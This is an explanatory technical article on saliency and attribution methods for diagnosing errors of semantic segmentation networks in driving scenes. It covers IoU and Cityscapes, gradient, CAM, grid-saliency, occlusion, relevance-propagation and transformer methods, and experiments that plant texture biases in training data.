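# Saliency explanations for diagnosing errors in semantic segmentation for driving

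## Road-scene segmentation and what a saliency map claims

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. In driving, the image is usually a frame from a camera behind the windscreen, and a neural network labels its pixels with classes such as road, person, rider, car and bicycle. A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each part of the frame by its supposed importance for one chosen prediction. Engineers use these maps to look for the reasons behind a wrong label. A more ambitious proposal is for the vehicle itself to compute the maps on the road and act on what they show.

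### From camera frame to class scores

The network takes in a frame as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. It outputs a grid of the same height and width, in which each pixel has one logit per class. A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before it turns scores into probabilities. *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (Varghese, Roß and colleagues, 2026) sets out the remaining two steps. The softmax function converts a pixel's logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the pixel's label.

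Suppose one pixel has a logit of 3 for rider, 2 for person and 1 for bicycle, with every other class far below. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is rider, the class with the highest score. Saliency methods generally work on the scores, because a small change in the image changes a score slightly, while the label stays the same until another class scores higher.

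Networks that produce an output for every pixel are called dense prediction networks. For a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel frame and 19 classes, such a network produces about 2.1 million labels and nearly 40 million logits.

Each of those logits depends on more than its own pixel. A grey pixel could belong to a road, a wall or a van, and only the pixels around it can show which. Convolutional networks gather evidence from neighbourhoods of increasing size, while transformer networks, the more recent design, let every patch of the image influence every other. The rider score on a cyclist's shoulder may therefore depend heavily on the wheel a metre below it. This is mostly useful, since a network that ignored surroundings would segment badly, but it also means that a label can depend on evidence nobody intended the network to use.

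### Between the camera and the steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of an automated vehicle as a sequence of stages. Sensors and maps establish where the vehicle is, and a perception module detects objects and marks the drivable area. A prediction module then forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, a planner chooses a trajectory, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and braking. Segmentation is part of perception, so its labels affect the vehicle's motion only through the later stages.

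The staged design helps engineers trace a malfunction to a particular module. However, Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that errors pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light can lead to a bad path and then a collision. A wrong segmentation label could have similar effects. If the perception module labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the prediction module may predict that the cyclist will move at walking pace.

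The alternative is a network that steers directly from images. ALVINN, built in 1989, took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarser laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units and output the curvature of the turn to take. It had no internal "road" label that an engineer could check. Industry has recently moved in this direction; according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's driving software replaced its staged stack with a single network in 2024. Hofmarcher, Unterthiner, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) argued instead, in *Visual Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving Using Semantic Segmentation*, for a tiered system with segmentation as its main component. They reasoned that a vehicle can explain its decisions only if it can first describe what it takes the scene to contain.

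Saliency maps can be used with both designs, but to answer different questions. For a network that plans or steers, the question is which parts of the images led to a given trajectory, and *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) asks exactly this. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses maps to check whether a steering network responds to lane markings and road edges. For a segmentation network, the question is narrower, such as why the network labeled a patch of the frame "rider", and the answer doesn't show what the vehicle will do about the rider.

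The designs are no longer clearly distinct, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the term "end-to-end" as overloaded. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that some end-to-end networks learn segmentation as an auxiliary task. These networks have a segmentation output to explain, but their steering need not depend on it, so a good explanation of the labels might not explain the driving well.

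### Measuring accuracy, and the Cityscapes dataset

The standard measure of segmentation quality is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. For a given class, it equals TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number of the class's pixels it misses. Counting correct pixels is a poor way to evaluate a segmentation because road and buildings fill most of the frame.

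Suppose a motorcycle covers 1,000 pixels, and the network labels 900 pixels as motorcycle, 800 of them correctly. Then TP is 800, FP is 100 and FN is 200, so the IoU is 800 / 1,100, or about 0.73. In a frame of two million pixels, these 300 errors alone would leave pixel accuracy above 99.9 per cent.

The first figure that papers report is mIoU, the mean IoU over all classes. It can be high even when a network fails completely on one class. For example, an IoU of 0.85 on eighteen classes and zero on the nineteenth gives an mIoU of about 0.81.

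Most studies of saliency for road scenes use the Cityscapes dataset, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) presented in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They drove a camera car through 50 cities, nearly all of them German, in spring, summer and autumn, and avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined every object in 5,000 of the images, which took more than an hour and a half per image on average. Of these images, 2,975 are for training, 500 are for validation, and 1,525 are for testing, with their labels kept hidden so that networks can be compared fairly. Another 20,000 images have rough labels.

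Cityscapes defines 30 classes but grades networks on only 19, because the rest were too rare. Each finely labelled image is the twentieth frame of a 30-frame clip recorded at 17 frames per second. The other 29 frames have no fine labels. A high mIoU on Cityscapes therefore gives little information about rare things, and none about whether a network's labels stay consistent from one frame to the next. Cordts and colleagues also point out that a class's IoU pools all of its pixels over the whole test set, so one pedestrian close to the camera can outweigh many distant ones. For classes such as people and vehicles, they therefore added a second score that weights an object's pixels more heavily the smaller the object is relative to the average for its class.

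Scores on the Cityscapes benchmark are now high. The four single-frame networks that Varghese and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 73 and 82 per cent mIoU on its images from Frankfurt and Münster. The same designs scored between 51 and 62 per cent on BDD100k, a more varied collection of driving videos.

### What a saliency map claims

In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019), Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues at Bosch claimed to be the first to extend saliency methods to dense prediction. They wrote that saliency methods highlight parts of the input that "presumably" have a high relevance for the prediction. Some methods compute how steeply a class score rises or falls with each pixel, and others blot out parts of the image and measure how the score changes. With either approach, the resulting map is a claim that some parts of the frame mattered more than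 others to the network for that score.

A saliency map is a claim about how the network used its input, not about whether the label is right. In one of the Bosch group's images, the network labels a cow standing on a road as a horse. The saliency map highlights the surroundings as responsible, and when the researchers removed them, the network correctly labelled the animal as a cow. The map was useful because people already knew that the animal was a cow. A network could rely on the same stretch of road to label a real horse correctly, and the map could look the same.

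A saliency map also doesn't show whether the reliance is a fault. Context bias is a learned reliance on surroundings that accompany a class in the training data but do not define it. Asphalt under a hoof clearly fits this definition. A bicycle under a person is harder to judge, because being on a bicycle is much of what makes a person a rider. Someone has to decide how much the network should rely on the bicycle.

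A saliency map also highlights locations but doesn't show what the network found in them. A bright patch on a bicycle could mean the wheel, the frame or the colour of the paint. The network may not have used the highlighted locations at all, so a map's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network uses, needs to be tested separately.

The term "saliency map" has an older, separate meaning in traffic research, where it means a map that predicts where a human driver will look. *Where, What, Why* (2025) estimates how likely a driver is to attend to each pixel of a scene. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) include visual salience among the things that make part of a street worth attention. A gaze map and a network's attribution map of the same frame can differ without either being wrong. For example, a driver may watch a child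 at the kerb, while the network's label for the child may depend on the pavement behind her.

### Choosing a target region

Saliency methods developed around image classification, in which, as Huang and colleagues put it, a network assigns one label to the entire image. Explaining the label "car" then means explaining a single car score. A segmentation network has a car score at every pixel, so someone must first choose a target region, the set of output pixels whose predicted label is to be explained. The Bosch group calls this region the request mask.

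Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, suggest that the explanation of a region can be pictured as a weighted sum of separate explanations for each output pixel, with zero weight for pixels outside the region. The paper explains a whole bus this way, and then only its wheels.

The choice of target region can affect what a saliency map reveals about an error. Hoyer and colleagues discuss a Cityscapes image of a pedestrian pushing a stroller, in which the network labels the arms, head and shoulders as rider and the rest of the body as person. A single map for the whole figure would mix the explanations for the correct and incorrect labels. With a separate target region for each part, the map for the rider pixels highlights the arms and the stroller's handles, while the map for the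 person pixels does not. The researchers suspect that the pose of the arms caused the error, perhaps along with the handles' resemblance to handlebars.

Errors of omission are harder to examine. If a network labels a cyclist as road, its output contains no rider segment to explain, so an engineer has to take the outline from the true labels and ask why the network classified those pixels as road.

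Even with a sensible target region, a saliency map can be accurate but uninformative. Dreyer and colleagues observe that attribution maps for segmentation often resemble the predicted mask, so a map meant to explain why the network labelled certain pixels as a car may simply highlight the car. One remedy is to study the object's context, meaning everything in the image outside the object. The Bosch method keeps the object visible, blanks out the rest of the frame and looks for the smallest piece of context that restores the original score. If the object is enough by itself, the context map is empty.

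### Three faults and two uses

Saliency maps might help to diagnose several kinds of fault. The first is context bias. In a street scene from Hoyer and colleagues, the network correctly labels a cyclist's legs as rider but labels the upper body as person. The bicycle is salient for the legs but not for the torso. It is sensible for a network to use bicycles to recognise riders, but it may make mistakes when a parked car hides the bicycle or when someone is only walking beside one.

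A segmentation network lacks temporal consistency when its predictions on successive video frames disagree even after motion is accounted for. In a clip that Varghese and colleagues reproduce, the labels on a motorcycle and some bicycles change across three consecutive frames, in less than a fifth of a second, though the objects hardly change. A saliency map of a single frame cannot reveal this inconsistency. At best, comparing maps from neighbouring frames might suggest which evidence the network gained or lost between them.

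The remaining fault concerns objects, appearances or combinations that are rare in the training data or absent from it. *OoDIS* (2024) uses the stock example of a deer in the middle of the road. The benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) treats any previously unseen object as an anomaly, and according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), its images include an elephant, a cow and a horse on or near the road. The 19 Cityscapes classes include none of these animals. A network trained on only those classes must still assign one of them to every pixel, so it will mislabel the deer, perhaps as a person or as road. The cow that was labelled a horse is a milder case, because that network did have a class for cows and only the setting was unusual. More training pictures of cows on roads might fix that error, but the deer requires a new class or some way for the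 network to signal that no class fits.

The usefulness of a saliency map depends heavily on who uses it and when. Engineers working offline with recorded frames may have the true labels. They can choose the target region by hand, run a slow method overnight, and test a suspicion by editing the image and rerunning the network. They then use the results to decide what to do about the network, such as which new training images to collect.

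In a moving vehicle, however, there are no true labels, so software has to pick the target region from the network's own output, which may be wrong. It has to finish while the result is still useful. No engineer is there to inspect the saliency map, so a fixed rule must reduce the map to a number and use that number to decide whether to warn. Such software is a runtime monitor, a component that checks a network during operation and warns when its output should not be trusted.

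Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Braunschweig drew the same distinction for a different tool in *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving* (2020). They proposed a score for flickering labels and suggested using it either offline, to evaluate networks and select new training data, or in the vehicle, as an observer that runs beside the perception modules and sends warnings to a rule-based system. Their score is already a number and needs no saliency map. A misleading map may waste an engineer's afternoon when used offline, but in a runtime monitor it could make the car brake for no reason or leave a real failure without a warning.

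## How saliency maps are computed for a segmented region

Most saliency methods for segmentation first reduce the target region to a single number. Let T be the target region and sₚ(x) the logit that the network gives the chosen class at pixel p of image x. The region's score is then

S(x) = (1/|T|) Σ sₚ(x), summed over the pixels p in T,

where |T| is the number of pixels in the region. Some papers leave out the division, which changes the overall brightness of a gradient map but not its pattern.

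Other papers use softmax probabilities instead of logits, and this choice matters more. The earlier pixel had logits of 3 for rider, 2 for person and 1 for bicycle. If a change to the image raises only the person logit, to 4, the rider probability falls from 0.67 to 0.26 even though the rider logit is still 3. A map of the rider probability would include the cause of that fall, which a map of the rider logit would miss. The probability is therefore usually the better score to explain when an engineer wants to know why a network confused two classes.

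### Gradients with respect to pixels

The simplest map uses the derivative of S with respect to each pixel. A pixel has three colour values, so the method takes the absolute value of each derivative and adds the three together:

M(p) = Σ |∂S/∂x(p)|, summed over the three colours.

Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, produces all of these derivatives in one backward pass. *Neuroscope* (Schorr, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolbox that does this for traffic scenes, differentiating the whole score map of a class such as car.

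The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so opposing effects within a region can cancel out. If brightening a pixel raises the rider score on a cyclist's shoulder and lowers it equally on the hip, that pixel has a value of zero in a map for the whole figure. Separate maps for the shoulder and the hip would both highlight it.

A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. Schorr and colleagues note that a feature can contribute a lot to a score even when changing it slightly has little effect. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 4 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 4. At a brightness of 1 the gradient is zero, although the pixel accounts for the entire score.

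Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. In the example, the gradient is 8 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 4. The usual form of the method then multiplies this average by the pixel's value, so that the contributions add up to the difference between the real image's score and the black image's score. Hoyer and colleagues left out the multiplication when they adapted the method to target regions. The values in their maps no longer add up to that difference, but a black tyre can still show up, whereas multiplying by its pixel value of zero would always erase it.

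SmoothGrad instead averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with random noise added, because the gradient of a single image tends to be speckled. Hoyer and colleagues used 25 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the image's range of values. To get a context map from any of these methods, they set the saliency values inside the target region to zero.

Guided backpropagation produces cleaner saliency maps by discarding negative gradients wherever the backward pass crosses a ReLU, a function in many networks that replaces negative values with zero. Schorr and colleagues found these maps sharper than plain gradient maps, but warn that they are neither fully faithful to the network nor specific to the chosen class.

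### Class activation maps

A second group of gradient-based methods stops the backward pass at an internal layer. Such a layer holds a stack of small grids, or channels, and each channel records how strongly some learned pattern is present at each location. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted the classification method Grad-CAM to segmentation in this way. Their version, Seg-Grad-CAM, gives each channel one weight, the average gradient over the channel's N cells:

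αₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂S/∂Fₖ(u,v), summed over all cells (u,v).

Here Fₖ is the grid of features in channel k. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

L(u,v) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Fₖ(u,v) ).

Software then enlarges L to the size of the image.

The averaging discards location. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, point out that a region in the bottom right of an image is unlikely to depend on the top left, yet Seg-Grad-CAM applies a channel's weight equally in both corners. A layer with two channels of 2 by 2 cells is enough to show the problem:

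| | Features | Gradients of the region's score |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | [[1, 0], [0, 2]] | [[2, 0], [0, 0]] |
| Channel 2 | [[0, 3], [1, 0]] | [[−0.8, 0], [0, 0]] |

The average gradients are 2/4 = 0.5 and −0.8/4 = −0.2. Multiplying the features by these weights and adding the channels gives [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1]]. Setting the negative values to zero then gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. The brightest cell is at the bottom right, where both gradients are zero, so a small change to the features there would not affect the region's score.

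The remedy is to multiply each feature by its own gradient before adding the channels:

L(u,v) = ReLU( Σₖ ∂S/∂Fₖ(u,v) × Fₖ(u,v) ).

In the example this gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]], so only the top-left cell is marked. The map's total is also easier to interpret. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, a 2025 driving study, describes a property called conservation, which means that a map's values should add up to the class score. If the remaining layers were linear with no constant terms, the score in the example would be exactly 2, which is the total of the element-wise map, whereas the averaged map adds up to 1.5.

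Two published methods use the element-wise product. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues, 2024) presents Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM, which follows the formula above directly. Seg-XRes-CAM pools the gradients over windows of adjustable size, using the mean or maximum, before multiplying. With a 1 by 1 window it is the same as Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM, and with mean pooling over the whole grid it is the same as Seg-Grad-CAM.

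The window affects how much of the image a map retains. Hasany and colleagues blanked out the parts of each image that scored below 0.2 on the map and ran the network on the rest. In their sample images, maximum pooling generally kept more of the image than mean pooling and preserved the original segment better. Mean pooling failed completely on one image of a bird. Hasany and colleagues say Seg-XRes-CAM maps are often too fine to contain enough evidence for the prediction.

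On a Cityscapes image, Rheude and colleagues found that Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM highlighted only car pixels for the class car, while Seg-Grad-CAM also highlighted sky, trees and street. The network may still have used the street, even though the first map doesn't highlight it. Each cell in a deep layer combines information from a wide area of the image, so a bright cell over the car may include evidence from the road beside it.

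Both kinds of map depend on the chosen layer. Vinogradova and colleagues worked with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small grid of features and then expands it again. They generally found the layers at the smallest grid more informative than those near the output. Early layers gave edge-like patterns, and layers closer to the output gave maps that increasingly resembled the predicted segment. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) likewise reports that maps from the last U-Net layers were uninformative. But the grid in a deep layer can become too coarse to show detail. Rheude and colleagues say their method fails on very small images for this reason.

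### Grid saliency

Perturbation-based methods define importance without a gradient, by altering the image and measuring how the score changes. Grid saliency (Hoyer et al.) searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves the score in the target region.

The method uses a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 at each location, where 1 keeps the original image and 0 replaces it with a filler image a, such as a plain grey. The altered image is

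x′ = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ a,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A good mask has to be small and also preserve the score, so the method minimises the sum of two costs:

λ × (sum of the mask's values) + (1/|T|) Σ max( sₚ(x) − sₚ(x′), 0 ), summed over the pixels p in T.

The first term increases with the area that the mask keeps. The second is the average drop in score in the target region, where sₚ now stands for the softmax probability. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

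For a context map, Hoyer and colleagues replace the plain filler a with an image of the object on a plain background, so that the mask selects only from the surroundings.

Suppose a cyclist's context consists of four cells, which contain a bicycle, road, a building and sky. The network gives the cyclist's pixels a rider probability of 0.90 in the full image and 0.50 when only the cyclist is visible. The table compares several masks at three values of λ.

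| Context kept | Rider probability | Lost score | Cost, λ = 0.02 | Cost, λ = 0.1 | Cost, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| Road | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Bicycle | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.07 | **0.15** | 0.55 |
| Bicycle and road | 0.90 | 0 | **0.04** | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| All four cells | 0.90 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

At the lowest λ, the best mask keeps the bicycle and the road. At the middle value it keeps only the bicycle, and at the highest it keeps nothing, even though the bicycle clearly matters to the network. An empty context map can therefore mean either that the object is enough by itself or that λ is too high. The amount of score lost distinguishes the two cases, and Hoyer and colleagues discarded Cityscapes results in which the mask restored less than about 90 per cent of the original score.

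A real mask has too many cells to try every combination, so the method starts from a partly transparent mask and improves it with gradient descent, which does not guarantee the best possible answer. On Cityscapes, Hoyer and colleagues used a mask of 16 by 32 cells, 80 steps and a λ of 0.01. They kept the mask coarse because a fine one can form odd pixel patterns that restore the score without showing anything meaningful. They also set mask values of 0.2 or less to zero at every step, because the mask otherwise tended to keep more of the image than necessary.

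The coarse grid makes small objects hard to explain. On a full-size Cityscapes frame, each cell covers 64 by 64 pixels. A distant pedestrian may fit inside a single cell together with the kerb, a pole and part of a parked car, and the mask cannot separate them. Hoyer and colleagues excluded objects smaller than 10,000 pixels, or about two and a half cells, from their main statistics.

Grid saliency also finds only evidence for a class. If pavement lowers the rider score, removing it raises the score, and the second loss term is still zero. The pavement is therefore left out of the map, even though it may be why the network labelled the rest of the cyclist's body as person. An engineer can look for such evidence by making a second map of the same pixels for the class person.

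*MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) applies a similar search to the object itself, to find out whether all of it is necessary for the segmentation. The method expands the predicted segment until the region is sufficient to reproduce the segmentation, then uses optimisation to remove the parts that aren't necessary.

### Occlusion, random masks and the choice of filler

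Occlusion is more direct. It covers one part of the image at a time and records the drop in the region's score:

importance of cell g = S(x) − S(x with g covered).

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) use this procedure with a fixed grid and take the mean class probability in the target region as the score. They note that a fixed grid can miss thin structures. In a street scene, a pole or the spokes of a wheel might fill only a small part of any cell.

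Occlusion can also miss evidence that the image contains twice. Suppose either wheel of a bicycle is enough to keep the rider score high. Covering one wheel doesn't change the score, because the other is still visible, so both get an importance of zero. Grid saliency would keep one wheel and drop the other, perhaps arbitrarily. Neither map would show that the network can use either wheel.

RISE covers many randomly chosen parts of the image at once. For each random mask, Hasany and colleagues ran the network on the masked image and used the Dice score to compare the new segment with the original one inside the target region. The Dice score is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas. The saliency map is the sum of all the masks, each weighted by its Dice score, so a location is bright if the segment tends to change little when that location is visible. They used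 2,000 masks per map and warn that too few tend to produce spurious patterns. Because the Dice score compares labels, a drop in the rider score that changes no labels does not affect the mask's weight.

All these methods must replace the covered pixels with something. Common choices are black, grey, the image's mean colour, noise or a blurred copy. None of these is neutral, so the measured drop depends on which one is used. A grey rectangle on a road scene could look like asphalt to the network, or its sharp edges could look like a vehicle. Blur removes the spokes of a bicycle but leaves a blue sky almost unchanged, so it would understate the sky's importance.

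A dark object on a black filler has little contrast, so the network may lose the object's outline even if the hidden context is irrelevant. In their experiments on synthetic images, Hoyer and colleagues therefore tried five shades from black to white for each image and used the one that best preserved the score when only the object was visible. Other researchers have filled the hidden area with plausible content from a generative model. This avoids an obvious grey patch, but the result then depends on what the model generates. An engineer can repeat the test with several fillers and distrust any highlighted area that appears with only one of them.

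Sakib and colleagues combine occlusion with the element-wise gradient map. If G is the gradient map and O the occlusion map, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their combined map is

0.65 × G × (1 + 0.35 × O) + 0.35 × O.

A location with the full value in only the gradient map scores 0.65, and one with the full value in only the occlusion map scores 0.35. A location with the full value in both scores about 1.23, which is more than the sum of the two. The combined score still depends on the filler used to compute the occlusion map.

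### Relevance propagation and internal features

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with a quantity of relevance at the output and passes it back through the network until it reaches the pixels. At each step, a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j, then the share that i receives is

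Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

The shares add up to Rⱼ, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Gradient and occlusion maps are not guaranteed to have this property.

To explain a segmentation, Dreyer and colleagues give a starting relevance of 1 to every pixel that the network assigned to the chosen class, and 0 to all others. Starting with the logits instead would give more influence to pixels the network classified with high confidence, which may not help when studying an object's uncertain edges.

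The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel out. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9. Since they sum to 1, the rule hands back relevances of 10 and −9, and over many layers such large opposing values produce a noisy map. Dreyer and colleagues compare several modified rules:

| Rule | What it changes | Shares in the example |
|---|---|---|
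| LRP-ε | Adds a tiny constant to the denominator | about 10 and −9 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 0.25 | Gives extra weight to positive contributions | about 3.6 and −2.6 |
| LRP-z⁺ | Ignores negative contributions | 1 and 0 |

The z⁺ rule gives the cleanest maps, but it removes all evidence against the prediction. Dreyer and colleagues use it for most of their illustrations, except in the first layer, where they use a flat rule that divides relevance equally among the connected pixels and smooths the final map.

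An LRP map still marks only places. L-CRP, which Dreyer and colleagues developed for segmentation and object detection, is meant to show what the network found there as well. They treat each channel of an internal layer as a separate "concept". To explain one concept c, they let relevance through that channel and block all the others in the same layer:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × δ × Rⱼ, where δ is 1 if neuron j belongs to channel c and 0 otherwise.

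The relevance that reaches the pixels forms a map for that concept alone. To find out what the channel represents, the researchers collect the images in which it was most relevant to a prediction and crop them to the relevant parts. A person then names what the crops have in common.

For a photograph of a school bus, L-CRP separated one channel whose examples showed bus wheels from another whose examples showed yellow next to black. An engineer could, for instance, then test the network on buses of other colours.

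Dreyer and colleagues select examples by relevance because a strongly active channel may have nothing to do with the object being explained. In one image, a channel for spotted skin was active on every giraffe, but its L-CRP map covered only the giraffe being explained. They also compute a context score for each concept, the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over many examples. A concept with 3 of its 10 units of positive relevance outside the object has a score of 0.3.

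The name people give a channel may not cover everything it responds to. In an object detector, Dreyer and colleagues found a channel that responded to the texture of waves, but also to blankets and feathers. Its context score varied between classes, so they compute the score separately for each class.

### Transformer segmentation networks

Perturbation-based methods need only the network's output, so they work on transformers without modification. The other families of methods depend on the network's architecture. A transformer computes a matrix of attention weights, which determine how much each image patch contributes to the representation of every other patch.

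It is tempting to use these weights directly as an explanation. Attention rollout multiplies them through the network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes the method as a recursion over layers,

Bₗ = (Aₗ + I) Bₗ₋₁, starting from B₀ = I,

where Aₗ is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads. The identity matrix I represents the part of each patch's information that skips the attention step. No class score appears in the formula, and *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) points out that rollout therefore gives the same map for every class. It could not help an engineer to find out why a network chose rider over person.

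Later variants make the map depend on the class. One weights the attention layers by the gradient of the class score. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes another, which propagates relevance for a specific class, keeps the positive contributions and averages over the heads. According to *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026), many hybrids use gradients only to weight the heads, so attention alone still determines the path from patch to patch.

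Relevance propagation needs new rules because attention multiplies values by weights, and both depend on the image. The method AttnLRP splits the relevance between the two and has a separate rule for the softmax that produced the weights. Many transformers also add a code for each patch's location to its contents, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) assigns relevance to these codes as well. In its tests on image classifiers, maps built from the position codes alone performed about as well as AttnLRP. That correction would not apply to SegFormer, a common segmentation transformer, which *Boosting LiDAR-Based Localization with Semantic Insight* (2025) describes as working without position codes.

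SegFormer raises a different problem because its hierarchical encoder reduces the resolution in stages. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier method that was reliable across all families of vision transformer. On five hierarchical networks, a simple extension of AttnLRP either lost all its relevance during the backward pass or inflated it several times over. The resulting maps still highlighted the right object, so a visual check would have missed the fault, but adding up the relevance would have revealed it.

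HiLRP breaks attention and resolution reduction into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two image-dependent quantities, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. Each has a rule that preserves total relevance, so a new architecture built from these operations needs no new rules. But HiLRP starts from one class logit for the whole image. To explain a segmented region, an engineer would have to start from the region's score and apply suitable rules to the decoder, the part of the network that turns features into a label for every pixel.

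Mask2Former, another widely used design, changes the score itself. It does not compute class scores for each pixel directly. As *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) explains, it has a set of learned queries, each of which predicts a segment. A query q produces class probabilities P_q(c) and a mask with a value m_q(p) at each pixel. *Glass Segmentation with Fusion of Learned and General Visual Features* (2026) builds its pixel scores from these two outputs, and the standard way to combine them is

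sₚ = Σ P_q(c) × m_q(p), summed over the queries q.

Suppose one query accounts for nearly all of the scores at a pixel on a cyclist. Its class probabilities are 0.6 for rider and 0.4 for person, and its mask value at the pixel is 0.9, so multiplying them gives scores of 0.54 and 0.36. If covering the bicycle changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, the scores become 0.27 and 0.54, and the label changes to person. If covering a nearby shadow instead lowers the mask value to 0.45, the scores fall to 0.27 and 0.18, and the label stays the same. A map of the rider score would give the bicycle and the shadow equal importance, because covering either one lowers that score to 0.27. To distinguish the two effects, an engineer can compute one map for the query's class probability and another for its mask value.

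Gradients also miss one way pixels affect a Mask2Former prediction. Each query attends only to the area inside its current predicted segment, and whether a pixel falls inside that area is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient. Covering part of the image and rerunning the network captures this effect.

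## Experiments with biases planted in the training data

It is hard to judge whether a saliency map of a real street image is right, because nobody knows in advance which parts of the image the network relies on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the true explanation depends on what the particular network learned, which may be far from what a person would look at. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a bias. They make training images in which an irrelevant feature appears alongside one class, train a network on them, and check whether its saliency maps highlight that feature.

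The check is unreliable if the network never learned the planted feature. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would leave out the central objects, and a test that assumed the network used them would count that as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting every weight of their main test network by hand, so they knew that it counted pixels of certain colours. With a trained network, researchers need separate evidence that it uses the planted feature.

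### Textured digits

In 2019, Hoyer and colleagues tested grid saliency, their method of searching for the smallest piece of context that restores a region's score, on greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image shows a handwritten digit filled with one texture, on a background with a second texture in its upper half and a third in its lower half. The textures come from a pool of 25. The network has to label every pixel as background or as one of the ten digits. Each training set has 50,000 images and each test set has 1,000.

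In the unbiased version of the data, any texture can appear with any digit. In the biased versions, one digit always appears with a particular background texture, which fills the upper or lower half at random. That texture appears only with that digit in the strong version, but can also appear behind other digits by chance in the weak version. Hoyer and colleagues did this for all ten digits with five textures each, and generated the training data five times with different random seeds.

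Even the weak bias makes the planted texture a strong clue to the digit. If the other digits draw both background textures evenly from the pool, about 8 per cent of their images contain the planted one. If all ten digits are also equally common, about 58 per cent of images with that texture show the tied digit, compared with 10 per cent of all images.

The researchers tested the networks on the unbiased images to find out whether they had learned the bias. The IoU of the digit tied to the texture fell clearly, and it fell further after training on the strong version. The networks also became worse at some other digits. When the planted texture was tied to the nine, for example, the network became worse at fours, probably because it mistook a four on the nine's texture for a nine.

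### Scores for detection and localisation

The saliency methods then had to reveal the bias from the biased images alone. This is closer to an engineer's position, since an unbiased set of street scenes is rarely available. Hoyer and colleagues scored each context map in two ways. Let M(p) be the map's value at pixel p, C the background around the digit, and B the half of the background with the planted texture. Then

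detection = Σ M(p) over C / |C|,

localisation = Σ M(p) over B / Σ M(p) over C.

Detection is the average saliency of the background. Localisation is the share of that saliency that falls in the correct half, so a map with evenly spread values scores about 0.5.

Suppose the background has 3,000 pixels, half of them with the planted texture. In one map, 600 pixels in that half have a value of 1 and all other background pixels have 0. In another, every background pixel has a value of 0.2. Both maps have a detection score of 0.2, but the first has a localisation score of 1 and the second only 0.5. A detection score also means little without the scores of other digits for comparison, because a network may use some background for every digit.

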